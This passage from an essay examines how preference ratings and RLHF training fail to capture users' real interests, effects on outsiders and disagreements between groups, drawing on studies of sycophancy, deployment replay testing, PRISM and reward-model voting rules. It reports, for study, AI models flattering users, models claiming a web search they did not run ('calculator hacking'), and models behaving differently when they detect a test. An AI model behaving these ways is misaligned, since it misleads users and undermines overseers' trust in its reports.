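Ratings supplied by a language model may also fail to reflect what people respond to. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and ranked them by votes against other answers to the same question. It then had language models write answers for four levels of engagement. For higher levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification, whereas people voted more for answers with feeling and memorable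 phrasing. For each of four model families, a predictor trained on the models' answers picked the most popular of four real answers 24 to 26% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

I wouldn't treat this as strong evidence about ratings. People upvote forum answers partly because the answers are funny or take a side the voters agree with, while someone asking a chatbot about a tax form may well prefer a step-by-step answer. But it does suggest that a model's predictions of what people like need to be checked with people in the setting where they will use the model.

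### The same model gives different judgments in different tasks

Requests change after release, and the judgments a model expresses can also change with the task. A developer that checks those judgments in one setting therefore learns less about other settings than it might hope.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has better vibes, cooler people or a higher life expectancy. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model made 126,000 choices, covering 15 countries, six questions and five settings, with 20 repeats for each order of the two countries.

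The researchers compared settings two at a time for each model and question, making 300 comparisons in all. The choices differed significantly in 111 of them (37%), while chance alone would produce about 15. Rewording the question or changing how randomly the model picks its words had much smaller effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least, so greater capability doesn't seem to remove this sensitivity.

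A second experiment examined how models value 50 outcomes, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. These exchange rates shifted between settings by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated two lives in one region as equal to one elsewhere when asked directly, a typical shift could raise the two to about five in a news article.

Some of these changes are harmless or even desirable. A video script is written in the user's voice, so a more opinionated tone may be appropriate there. The broad ordering of outcomes across categories also stayed the same, and the models' tendency to rank richer or poorer regions higher barely changed on factual questions. But in some comparisons, the answer to which country has a higher life expectancy did change, which is harder to defend. The settings were also all writing tasks, which leaves out most of what people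 now do with ChatGPT.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Because test prompts differ from real ones, OpenAI tests unreleased models on real conversations, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next answer, and a language model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of a tool. The share of answers that show a problem is the forecast of how often that problem will occur after release. OpenAI later repeats the measurement on real traffic to check the forecast.

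The team tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For problems that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the subset where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, the replay was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

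For GPT-5.4, though, simply assuming that every problem would stay as common as it was with the previous model did about as well overall as the replay. The replay was closer for 11 of 20 problems, and the researchers' preregistered test found no support for the claim that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it didn't. The predictions were also not made entirely in advance, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes but used a version of the method that they had updated after GPT-5.4 came out.

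Their worst forecast concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation and behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and got 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of this error came from technical differences between the replay and the live product. On its own, using conversations with an older model caused an error of about 2.5-fold at its largest, because requests had changed too little from one release to the next to make the forecasts much less accurate.

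WildChat gives some idea of how a longer time gap affects forecasts. Replaying its conversations, which were two to three years old, produced forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent company data. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size gives a forecast of about 4 or about 24. In 63.9% of cases, the replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% by chance. This makes WildChat a weak but useful guide that is available to anyone. Replaying its conversations even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although nobody had seen that behaviour when the conversations took place.

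It works less well for agents. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six agent-related problems as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, so it probably comes from a different calculation. A separate statistical score was also significantly worse for the six, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

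An agent's work is hard to replay with a new model, because the new model may take a step that the old one never took, and running it on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the responses of the outside software, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. Without extra help for the imitating model, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With access to the original session, a copy of the code, past responses and read-only connections to online services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart. However, the same model, GPT-5.4, was both imitator and judge, and it judged realism rather than consequences.

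Replay is also harder for models to recognise as a test than ordinary tests are. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real ones. A model that behaves better when it detects a test therefore has fewer cues during replay.

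However, the method regenerates only one answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve forecasts of the problems OpenAI counts. But a grader can find those problems in a single answer, and their rates don't show whether users, let alone the restaurant, were better off afterwards. The method is also likely to miss rare disasters, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

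New features are a harder problem, because old conversations contain no requests for them. When OpenAI released a new image generator in the spring of 2025, multimedia use of ChatGPT jumped within weeks, then settled above its earlier level. Replaying conversations from the month before would have given those requests a share close to zero, and as in the worked example, no weighting could have corrected this.

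## Can answers that please each user be bad for the public?

If a developer solved every problem described so far, its raters would see the requests that users really make and always pick the answer the user would pick. Their ratings would still leave out how an answer affects people outside the conversation. They would also leave out the combined effect of millions of people receiving similar answers, each harmless by itself.

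### People outside the conversation

Take the two restaurant reviews again. Suppose the scathing one is worth +1 to the user and costs each of the 20 people who work at the restaurant 0.1, in lost tips and shifts. A rater who stands in for the user scores it at +1, but its total effect is

1 − (20 × 0.1) = −1

Suppose also that the measured review is worth +0.5 to the user and does not harm the staff. The rater picks the scathing review, although the measured one is worth 1.5 more to everyone combined.

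A thousand such raters would only estimate the +1 more precisely. Sampling raters from the whole population wouldn't help much either. If a developer picked 40 people at random from a country of 50 million, the chance that one of them worked at this restaurant would be about 1 in 60,000.

Economists call effects like this externalities. The sum above treats the user's satisfaction and a waiter's lost tips as amounts of the same thing, which many philosophers would dispute. Externalities can also be good. A harsh but accurate review spares other diners a bad meal, and an assistant that talks a user out of sending an angry email helps the recipient. Ratings miss those benefits too, so leaving out effects on other people doesn't always make models worse for the public. It does when users like answers that hurt others, and the best experimental evidence of this concerns flattery.

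### Flattery and the other person in a quarrel

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them more than it should. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

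The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than humans do, could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On general advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher", which could mean 58% or 87%. The chart labels each model with its difference from 39%, which suggests 87%.

The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Participants then rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

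| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as from a human or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

(The percentages compare flattering with non-flattering replies.) Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed source made a significant difference to these results.

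The work's 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that participants rated the quality of flattering replies about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. A developer that trained on these quality ratings would therefore reward its model for leaving the other person out.

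The experiments measured what people said they would do. Nobody contacted the other party to the conflict, so the experiments don't show whether fewer apologies followed. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison may also overstate the harm of flattery, because being told that you are wrong could make you readier to apologise than getting no advice would.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed that second problem by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is evidence against the more alarming reading of Cheng and colleagues' results, although blame is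 not the same as willingness to apologise.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned each person to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. People with the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others or feel less understood by them.

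In a further experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful.

So there is good evidence that people prefer flattery, and weaker evidence that it makes them treat others worse.

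### How training can amplify a slight preference

Flattery can spread even when raters only slightly prefer it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how the RLHF objective affects a small bias towards agreement. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its earlier probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. As before, r is the reward and β is the size of the penalty for change.

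Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 55% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the agreeing answer a score 0.2 points higher. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, training raises the rate of agreement to 54% with β = 0.2 and to 76% with β = 0.1.

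Real scores vary within each group, so the paper proves a more general condition. Training increases agreement exactly when agreeing is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the answers the earlier model would give. If training changes the model only a little, this condition reduces to agreeing answers having a higher average score.

Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons, and the reward can still be higher for correcting the user. If they prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds come to about −0.11. The average is negative because the strong preference for correction in the tenth comparison outweighs the mild preferences for agreement in the other nine.

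Shapira and colleagues also tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. For roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

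The reward models still favoured the truth on most questions. The mathematics also assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, and the test covered factual questions with correct answers, not disputes. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a false claim, but its authors haven't tested their version, and it would need a reliable way to detect such agreement.

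One of their conjectures is that ratings from the people who wrote the prompts will produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent raters. A rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it, and the user is the person most likely to hold it. This is untested, though the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery in April 2025 is a possible example. If the conjecture is right, choosing raters who are more like users would make flattery worse.

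### When every answer is good and the total is not

Some losses don't appear in any single answer. For example, stories, essays or opinions can become less varied, but a rater who sees only one user's story can't compare it with other users' stories.

For *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories with no help, with one idea from GPT-4, or with up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by about 8% and usefulness ratings, which included whether the story was fit to publish, by about 9%. But the stories written with AI ideas were more alike than those written without them, so readers of the whole collection got less variety.

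That experiment used one early model and one narrow task, so it can't show how large the effect is now. It also can't show whether the effect lasts, and experiments that ran for longer or passed ideas between participants had conflicting results. In *When ChatGPT Is Gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues followed 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over several days. When the ChatGPT users later worked without it, their creativity fell back to its earlier level, but their ideas remained more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people example ideas before they added their own, which became examples for later participants. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, but no better.

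This may be because the people in the second experiment saw AI ideas alongside human ones, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers each used the same model separately. If so, the loss of variety depends on how people use a model.

Training on ratings could add to the problem. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data, a reward model ranks answers by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative. Critics of this rule have long complained that it favours bland options that most people accept over distinctive ones that some love and others hate. This argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how bland any particular assistant will be.

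### What people choose and what they endorse

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Amartya Sen objected to the way economists often infer a person's interests from her choices, because people also act on concerns that don't serve their own welfare. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy when another person's suffering upsets you and helping makes you feel better. If the suffering doesn't upset you but you think it is wrong and act against it even though this leaves you worse off, Sen calls that commitment. A theory that infers your welfare from your choices can't account for commitment.

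The philosopher Mark Sagoff made a related distinction between consumers and citizens in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He had asked his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many of them would have enjoyed the resort as consumers, and few would ever have hiked in the valley, but almost all of them opposed the plan as citizens.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked their 500 participants which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, which is a question for them as consumers. A question for them as citizens might be which chatbot should advise a friend they have just quarrelled with. Participants could easily reject the flattering chatbot for that role, but neither team of researchers asked that question.

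An obvious objection is that citizens can make these judgments without sacrifice or much thought. A student who opposes a ski resort gives up nothing by saying so, and she has little reason to study the plan because her opinion won't settle the matter. In 1957, Anthony Downs made much the same point about voters. Citizens may also know less about the case than the user, who has lived through the quarrel. And their judgments can be intrusive, as when some people want assistants to refuse to discuss contraception with anyone.

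I think these objections count more against relying on quick opinion polls than against the distinction itself.

People can also rate an answer without facing its full consequences, since a paid rater doesn't have to live with the answer, and a user who chooses in private may know nothing about its effect on others. The objection about intrusiveness is harder to answer. It gives a developer reason to consult citizens about answers that affect other people, and to leave users alone when they ask about their own affairs.

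### A formula for public spirit

Even a developer that knew what everyone wanted would need a rule for trading one person's interest against the rest. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer several, including one they call public-spirit alignment. The developer maximises a weighted average of everyone's welfare, but limits what any one person may lose compared with a reference model, such as the one now in service:

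(1 − γ) × the person's loss ≤ γ × the gain in average welfare

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much public spirit the rule requires of people. At 0, nobody may lose anything. At 0.5, a person may lose up to the average gain. At 1, only the average counts.

In the restaurant example, suppose that the review is the model's only task, that all 21 people count equally, and that the current model writes the scathing version. Replacing it with an answer that affects nobody would lower the user's welfare by 1 and raise that of each of the 20 staff by 0.1. Average welfare would rise by 1/21, or about 0.05, so the rule allows the change only if γ is at least 21/22, or about 0.95. If the current model instead gives the answer that affects nobody, switching to the scathing review would lower average welfare, and the developer wouldn't do it at any γ. A low γ therefore protects whoever benefits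 from the reference model, including people who benefit at others' expense.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best outcome under such limits is also the best under an ordinary weighted sum that gives extra weight to people whose limits have been reached. As γ rises, more of that extra weight shifts from those people's own preferences to the average. A developer can therefore build the rule into its objective without inventing a new kind of optimisation.

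The proof assumes that everyone's preferences are known and are weighted sums of an answer's features, and that the developer knows roughly what people will ask. The developer also chooses γ, the weights and the reference model. The framework can include the restaurant's staff, but someone would first have to find out what they want. The paper's tests on real data count only the welfare of the people who supplied the choices, and the public-spirit rule isn't among the rules compared.

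### Can raters be told to think of others?

A simpler remedy is to instruct raters to consider other people, which should help with foreseeable harm in a single answer. A rater can see that a review accuses a named waiter of theft, or that advice about a quarrel never mentions the other person, and can mark the answer down. This takes much less guessing than answering the question about potential harm that OpenAI dropped.

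Instructions can't do the same for the combined effect of many answers. Suppose a resident asks an assistant for a letter objecting to a planning application. One well-argued letter helps the council. But if 50,000 residents send letters with the same three arguments, the council learns little about what each of them thinks, and may stop reading. The rater sees the same good letter in both cases, so her rating can't depend on how many other people will receive one like it.

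Raters can't detect very small harms either, for a similar reason. The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and they needed hundreds of people in each group to detect it. A participant could hardly have noticed it in her own life, and a rater reading one conversation would have even less chance. They point out that such small effects could add up across hundreds of millions of users. The effect could also fade after the first three weeks, and finding out would require longer studies of the model's users.

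Developers can measure uniformity better than raters can, because they can compare thousands of answers to similar requests. They could then reward variety during training. But they would have to decide how much quality to give up for it, and a rater's choice between two planning letters doesn't show how different the other 49,999 should be.

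## How do interests differ between populations, and what does pooling ratings do to the differences?

The restaurant's staff had no say in how anyone rated the reviews. The people who do give ratings want different things from an assistant, and some have far more at stake in an answer than others. A developer that trains one reward model on all their ratings settles those disagreements by a rule, even if nobody at the company chose that rule.

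### Who likes which model

PRISM is one of the few public datasets that link ratings of chatbot answers to the people who gave them. Over a month in late 2023, researchers surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to spend some conversations on their values and some on issues that divide their community. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant scored every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect" and continued with the highest-scoring model.

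Survey participants mostly agreed that it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful. Average importance scores for these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100, and most people's scores were close to the average. Participants agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and scores spread widely on both sides.

Participants ranked the models differently depending on where they came from. Google's PaLM 2 came second overall but ranked four places lower among Americans. A small Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. People in every region largely agreed on the worst models, as the bottom three in the overall ranking never moved more than one place.

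Some of the changes in rank between regions may be noise, since rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants could barely separate the top ten models. The regional samples are also narrower than their names suggest. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that the African participants came from a single country. Everyone in the study spoke English and found it through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All 21 models are now obsolete, so their rankings no longer matter, but they show that the top model can depend on whom a developer asks.

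Differences within a country can be at least as important. In the American sample, which roughly matched the census, participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others. That is above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another model more than half the time. People who asked the same question also disagreed about the answers. In one cluster of conversations, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

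Raters can express a difference in preference only if the answers they compare differ in that respect. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied considerably more than the answers of 21 leading models. If both answers to a question about caring for an elderly parent put the user's career first, a rater who would put the parent first can't record that preference. The researchers therefore had a model write deliberately contrasting answers, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons of them in a dataset called Community Alignment.

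### One word, several demands

People who took PRISM's survey also wrote a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted all 1,500 responses by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and nobody opposed it. The next most common were kindness or friendliness (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%).

These low figures exaggerate the disagreement. The average reply was 40 words long, and people wrote down whatever came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention facts may have taken them for granted. The same participants rated factual answers as very important when asked about them directly.

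The disagreement about what truthfulness means is more serious. Most of those who asked for it only used a word such as "accurate" or "factual", but others explained what they meant. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted claims backed by reliable sources, preferably expert consensus. A smaller group cared about processes such as peer review or fact-checking. Some wanted the model to include unpopular views and reject political correctness.

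All of these people would accept the same answer about the boiling point of water, but they might not agree on an answer about vaccines. In one PRISM conversation, a participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, received factually correct replies, and considered them propaganda. A low score from that person would teach a reward model to avoid accurate answers, even though the person may well have asked for the truth.

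Other requests conflict. Of the 229 people who mentioned how human a model should seem, 57% wanted it to be more human, 33% wanted the opposite, and the rest were mixed. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will say), 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Many people also attached conditions, for example that a model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", which they can't express by choosing between two answers.

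Almost everyone who raised the subject agreed that a model shouldn't push opinions on its users. But they complained of opposite biases, from a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" to a "woke/liberal" one, so a model that satisfied some of them might look biased to others.

Demographic groups differed on average in the values they asked for. Men were about 13 percentage points less likely than women to ask for kindness, and Latin Americans were about 13 points less likely than the comparison group to ask for truthfulness. People in Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, which includes admitting uncertainty. Even with a 13-point gap, both groups include many people who asked for the value and many who didn't. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and two people who sorted the same replies agreed only moderately about which values the replies contained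 (κ = 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### Models among the nations

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs. In June 2026, The Economist put some of the survey's questions to 25 AI models and published the results as *AI models' values are very different from most people's*, which Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes at length. The Economist's article placed models and countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from "survival" (a concern with economic security and safety) to "self-expression" (a concern with personal freedom).

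Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that all but one of the models were in the self-expression half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further toward self-expression than Sweden, the most extreme country on that scale. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* reports that OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country. None of the models resembled the countries of Latin America or Africa.

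This comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because it sets each model, as a single respondent, against national averages. Sweden's average includes devout and traditional citizens, so many Swedes must be more secular than that average. A model that is more secular than any country's average may therefore be no more secular than millions of people. I find it more worrying that so many models are in the same part of the map, since someone with traditional values has few assistants to switch to.

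The models differed from one another, but not always by country of origin. *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were very similar, while R1 and V4 Flash, both from DeepSeek, were at opposite ends of the religious scale. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was unusually traditional. Earlier research had also found a Western tilt. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) cites two studies, with tens of thousands of participants in dozens of countries, in which GPT models answered more like Westerners than like anyone else.

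It is unclear how much raters contribute to the tilt. Why Evolution Is True attributes it to liberal academics who train the models, but The Economist's results can't separate the raters' influence from that of the training text. The training text clearly has an influence. Talkie, the one model outside the self-expression half, was trained only on writing published before 1931, and its answers rate God as extremely important. The Economist also describes research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government compared with the answers in English.

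The Economist surveyed the models in English, and Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's expressed values can change with the task. A survey score is therefore a rough guide to the advice a user in Lagos or Lima would receive.

### What pooling does to a disagreement

Suppose that American students ask an assistant how to pay for college. Answer A is short and covers loans and part-time work. Answer B is longer because it also explains Pell Grants, which the federal government gives to students from poorer families. Sixty per cent of the students don't qualify, and they gain 1 from getting A rather than B, because A saves them some reading. The other 40% qualify, and they lose 5, because with A they may never apply for the money. The average effect of giving A is

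0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

Now let the students act as raters, each choosing the answer that is better for them. Sixty per cent choose A. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that into a lead for A of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model therefore gives the higher score to A, which does more harm than good. A's lead would be 0.41 whether the poorer students lost 0.1 or 50, even though A is worse on average once they lose more than 1.5.

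Training then widens the majority's lead, just as it can amplify a slight preference for flattery. If the model starts by giving A and B equally often, a lead of 0.41 with β = 0.1 raises A's share to 98%. Hardly any student then hears about the grant, even though opinion was divided 60 to 40.

Majority votes in elections also ignore strength of feeling, but a minority with a lot at stake in an election can campaign, bargain for concessions or go to court. A rater who sees two answers on a screen has no such options, and may not know that other raters disagree. The sum again assumes that different people's gains and losses share a unit, but the example doesn't depend on exact units, because almost anyone would agree that losing a grant is worse than reading an extra paragraph.

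The developer may not notice the disagreement. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes using only one rater for each pair as the usual practice, and a single rating can't show how people divide over that pair. A 60 per cent preference for A could come from two groups with opposed interests, or from raters who mostly had no real opinion and chose more or less at random.

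Padmakumar and colleagues tested how well a popular reward model tracked such divisions. For 150 pairs of answers, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each one. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when a question had a single correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several acceptable answers. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because the estimates were three people's guesses about public opinion and the reward model was small even for its time.

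As a remedy, the researchers had a language model judge each training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to leave a wide gap between two scores only when the ten judgments agreed. The correlation for questions with several acceptable answers rose to 0.63. A reward model trained this way might reflect the students' 60–40 split more accurately, but it would still give A the higher score.

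### The voting rule inside the reward model

Pooling ratings amounts to majority voting when there are two answers, but follows the Borda count when there are more. In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that standard preference learning implicitly uses the Borda count when ratings depend on something missing from the training data, such as a student's family income.

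In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the options, and each option earns one point for every option ranked below it. The option with the most points wins. Critics blame bland answers on a rule that scores each option by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. That rule puts the options in the same order as a Borda count.

Adding a third answer, C, shows how this differs from majority voting. C covers only Pell Grants, at tedious length. Students who don't qualify for the grants rank the answers A, B, C, and those who qualify rank them B, C, A. The table gives the points per 100 students.

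| Answer | From the 60 who don't qualify | From the 40 who qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no grants) | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B (mentions grants) | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C (only grants) | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although A would beat either rival by 60 to 40 in a direct vote. If raters see every pair equally often, the fitted reward model scores B about 0.3 points above A. With only two answers, A was 0.41 points ahead, and the students' preferences are still the same. The rule can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known failures.

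In this example the failure is welcome, because C lets the poorer students show that they put A last. But they would have lost if the developer's model had never written C, which nobody ranks first. The rewards that ratings produce can therefore depend on which answers happened to be in the pool.

The Borda count still gives little weight to how much anyone stands to lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a fuller version of the same research, explains that if the values people place on different answers are roughly normally distributed, the rule converts each value into its percentile. A small improvement in value moves an answer up many percentiles near the middle of the distribution, but even a huge improvement barely moves it at the extremes, so very good and very bad outcomes count for less than they should. In the paper's example, which is also about Pell Grants, low-income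 students care a great deal about the information but get too little weight.

The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. Students who don't qualify want A to win. When they compare B with C, they prefer B, but each student who claims to prefer C takes a point from B. If 21 of the 60 do this, B drops to 119 points and A wins with 120. C rises only to 61, so there is little risk that the lie makes C win.

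A contractor paid per comparison probably won't try this, since she would need to care about the outcome and know roughly how other people rate. The danger is greater when a campaign group can organise many raters who share a goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that the incentive leaves RLHF vulnerable in deployment.

The comparison with voting is also imperfect, because a ballot has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless answers and changes as developers collect more data. The theorem is best read as describing which way pooled ratings lean.

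### Who is missing from a small panel

All of this assumes that every group takes part. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population and a developer picks 40 raters at random. The chance that none of them belongs to the group is

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

If a group makes up 2% of the population, a developer needs 149 randomly chosen raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one member. The developer can't tell from one member whether the rest of the group agrees. Estimating the group's opinion to within 10 percentage points would take about 96 members, and so a random panel of about 4,800 people. If the developer then pools all the ratings, those from the group will still make up only 2% of the total.

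Real panels aren't random, and this usually makes matters worse. A developer that hires only English speakers will miss a group that speaks no English however many people it recruits. (Drawing panels by lot and reweighting raters are partial remedies, and both belong with organised public input.)

Kirk and colleagues tested how a panel's size and membership affect its choice of model. They repeatedly drew panels of between 10 and 100 people from PRISM's American and British samples, let each panel choose its favourite model, and checked how much other participants liked that model. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that other participants liked less. Panels of 100 men generally made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than mixed panels of 100 did.

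Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the whole sample than representative panels did, but worse for its non-white members. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panels.

A model can match the average of a population and still be wrong about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. Option A is preferred by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, but a model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, while its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

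### A reward for each group

If the developer knows which students qualify for a grant, it can stop pooling ratings and train a separate reward model for each group, which would show that the two groups want opposite things. It can then combine the two rewards by whatever rule it thinks fair and defend that rule in public.

This is an improvement, but it doesn't recover the missing 5. Suppose nine out of ten students in each group choose the answer that suits their group. The first group's reward model then puts A ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2, and the second group's puts B ahead by the same amount. Weighting the scores by group size still leaves A ahead by 0.44. The scores measure how consistently people choose, and both groups are equally consistent, so the scores don't reflect that one group is saving half a minute while the other is losing a grant.

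A developer might decide to favour whichever group is worse off, but it can't tell from the scores which group that is. Only differences between scores in the same reward model are meaningful, so the level of one group's scores can't be compared with the level of another's. The developer needs another source of information about what each group stands to lose. It could ask people how much an answer matters to them, and PRISM's sliders are a step in that direction. Kirk and colleagues concede that such scores are noisier than simple choices and harder to compare between people.

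Someone also has to choose how to divide people into groups. Income matters for grants, but religion or age may matter more for other questions. Finer groups contain fewer raters, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that very fine divisions can produce uncertain estimates and encourage unsupported assumptions about a group's members. But the disagreements within PRISM's American sample suggest that a single reward for all Americans would have much the same problem as a single reward for everyone.

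Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require dividing people into groups. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, and a wide range is a sign that people may disagree. In their experiments, the method detected hidden differences in the data and made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. In the students' case, it could alert the developer that answer A divides people, but the developer would still have to find out why and decide what to do.

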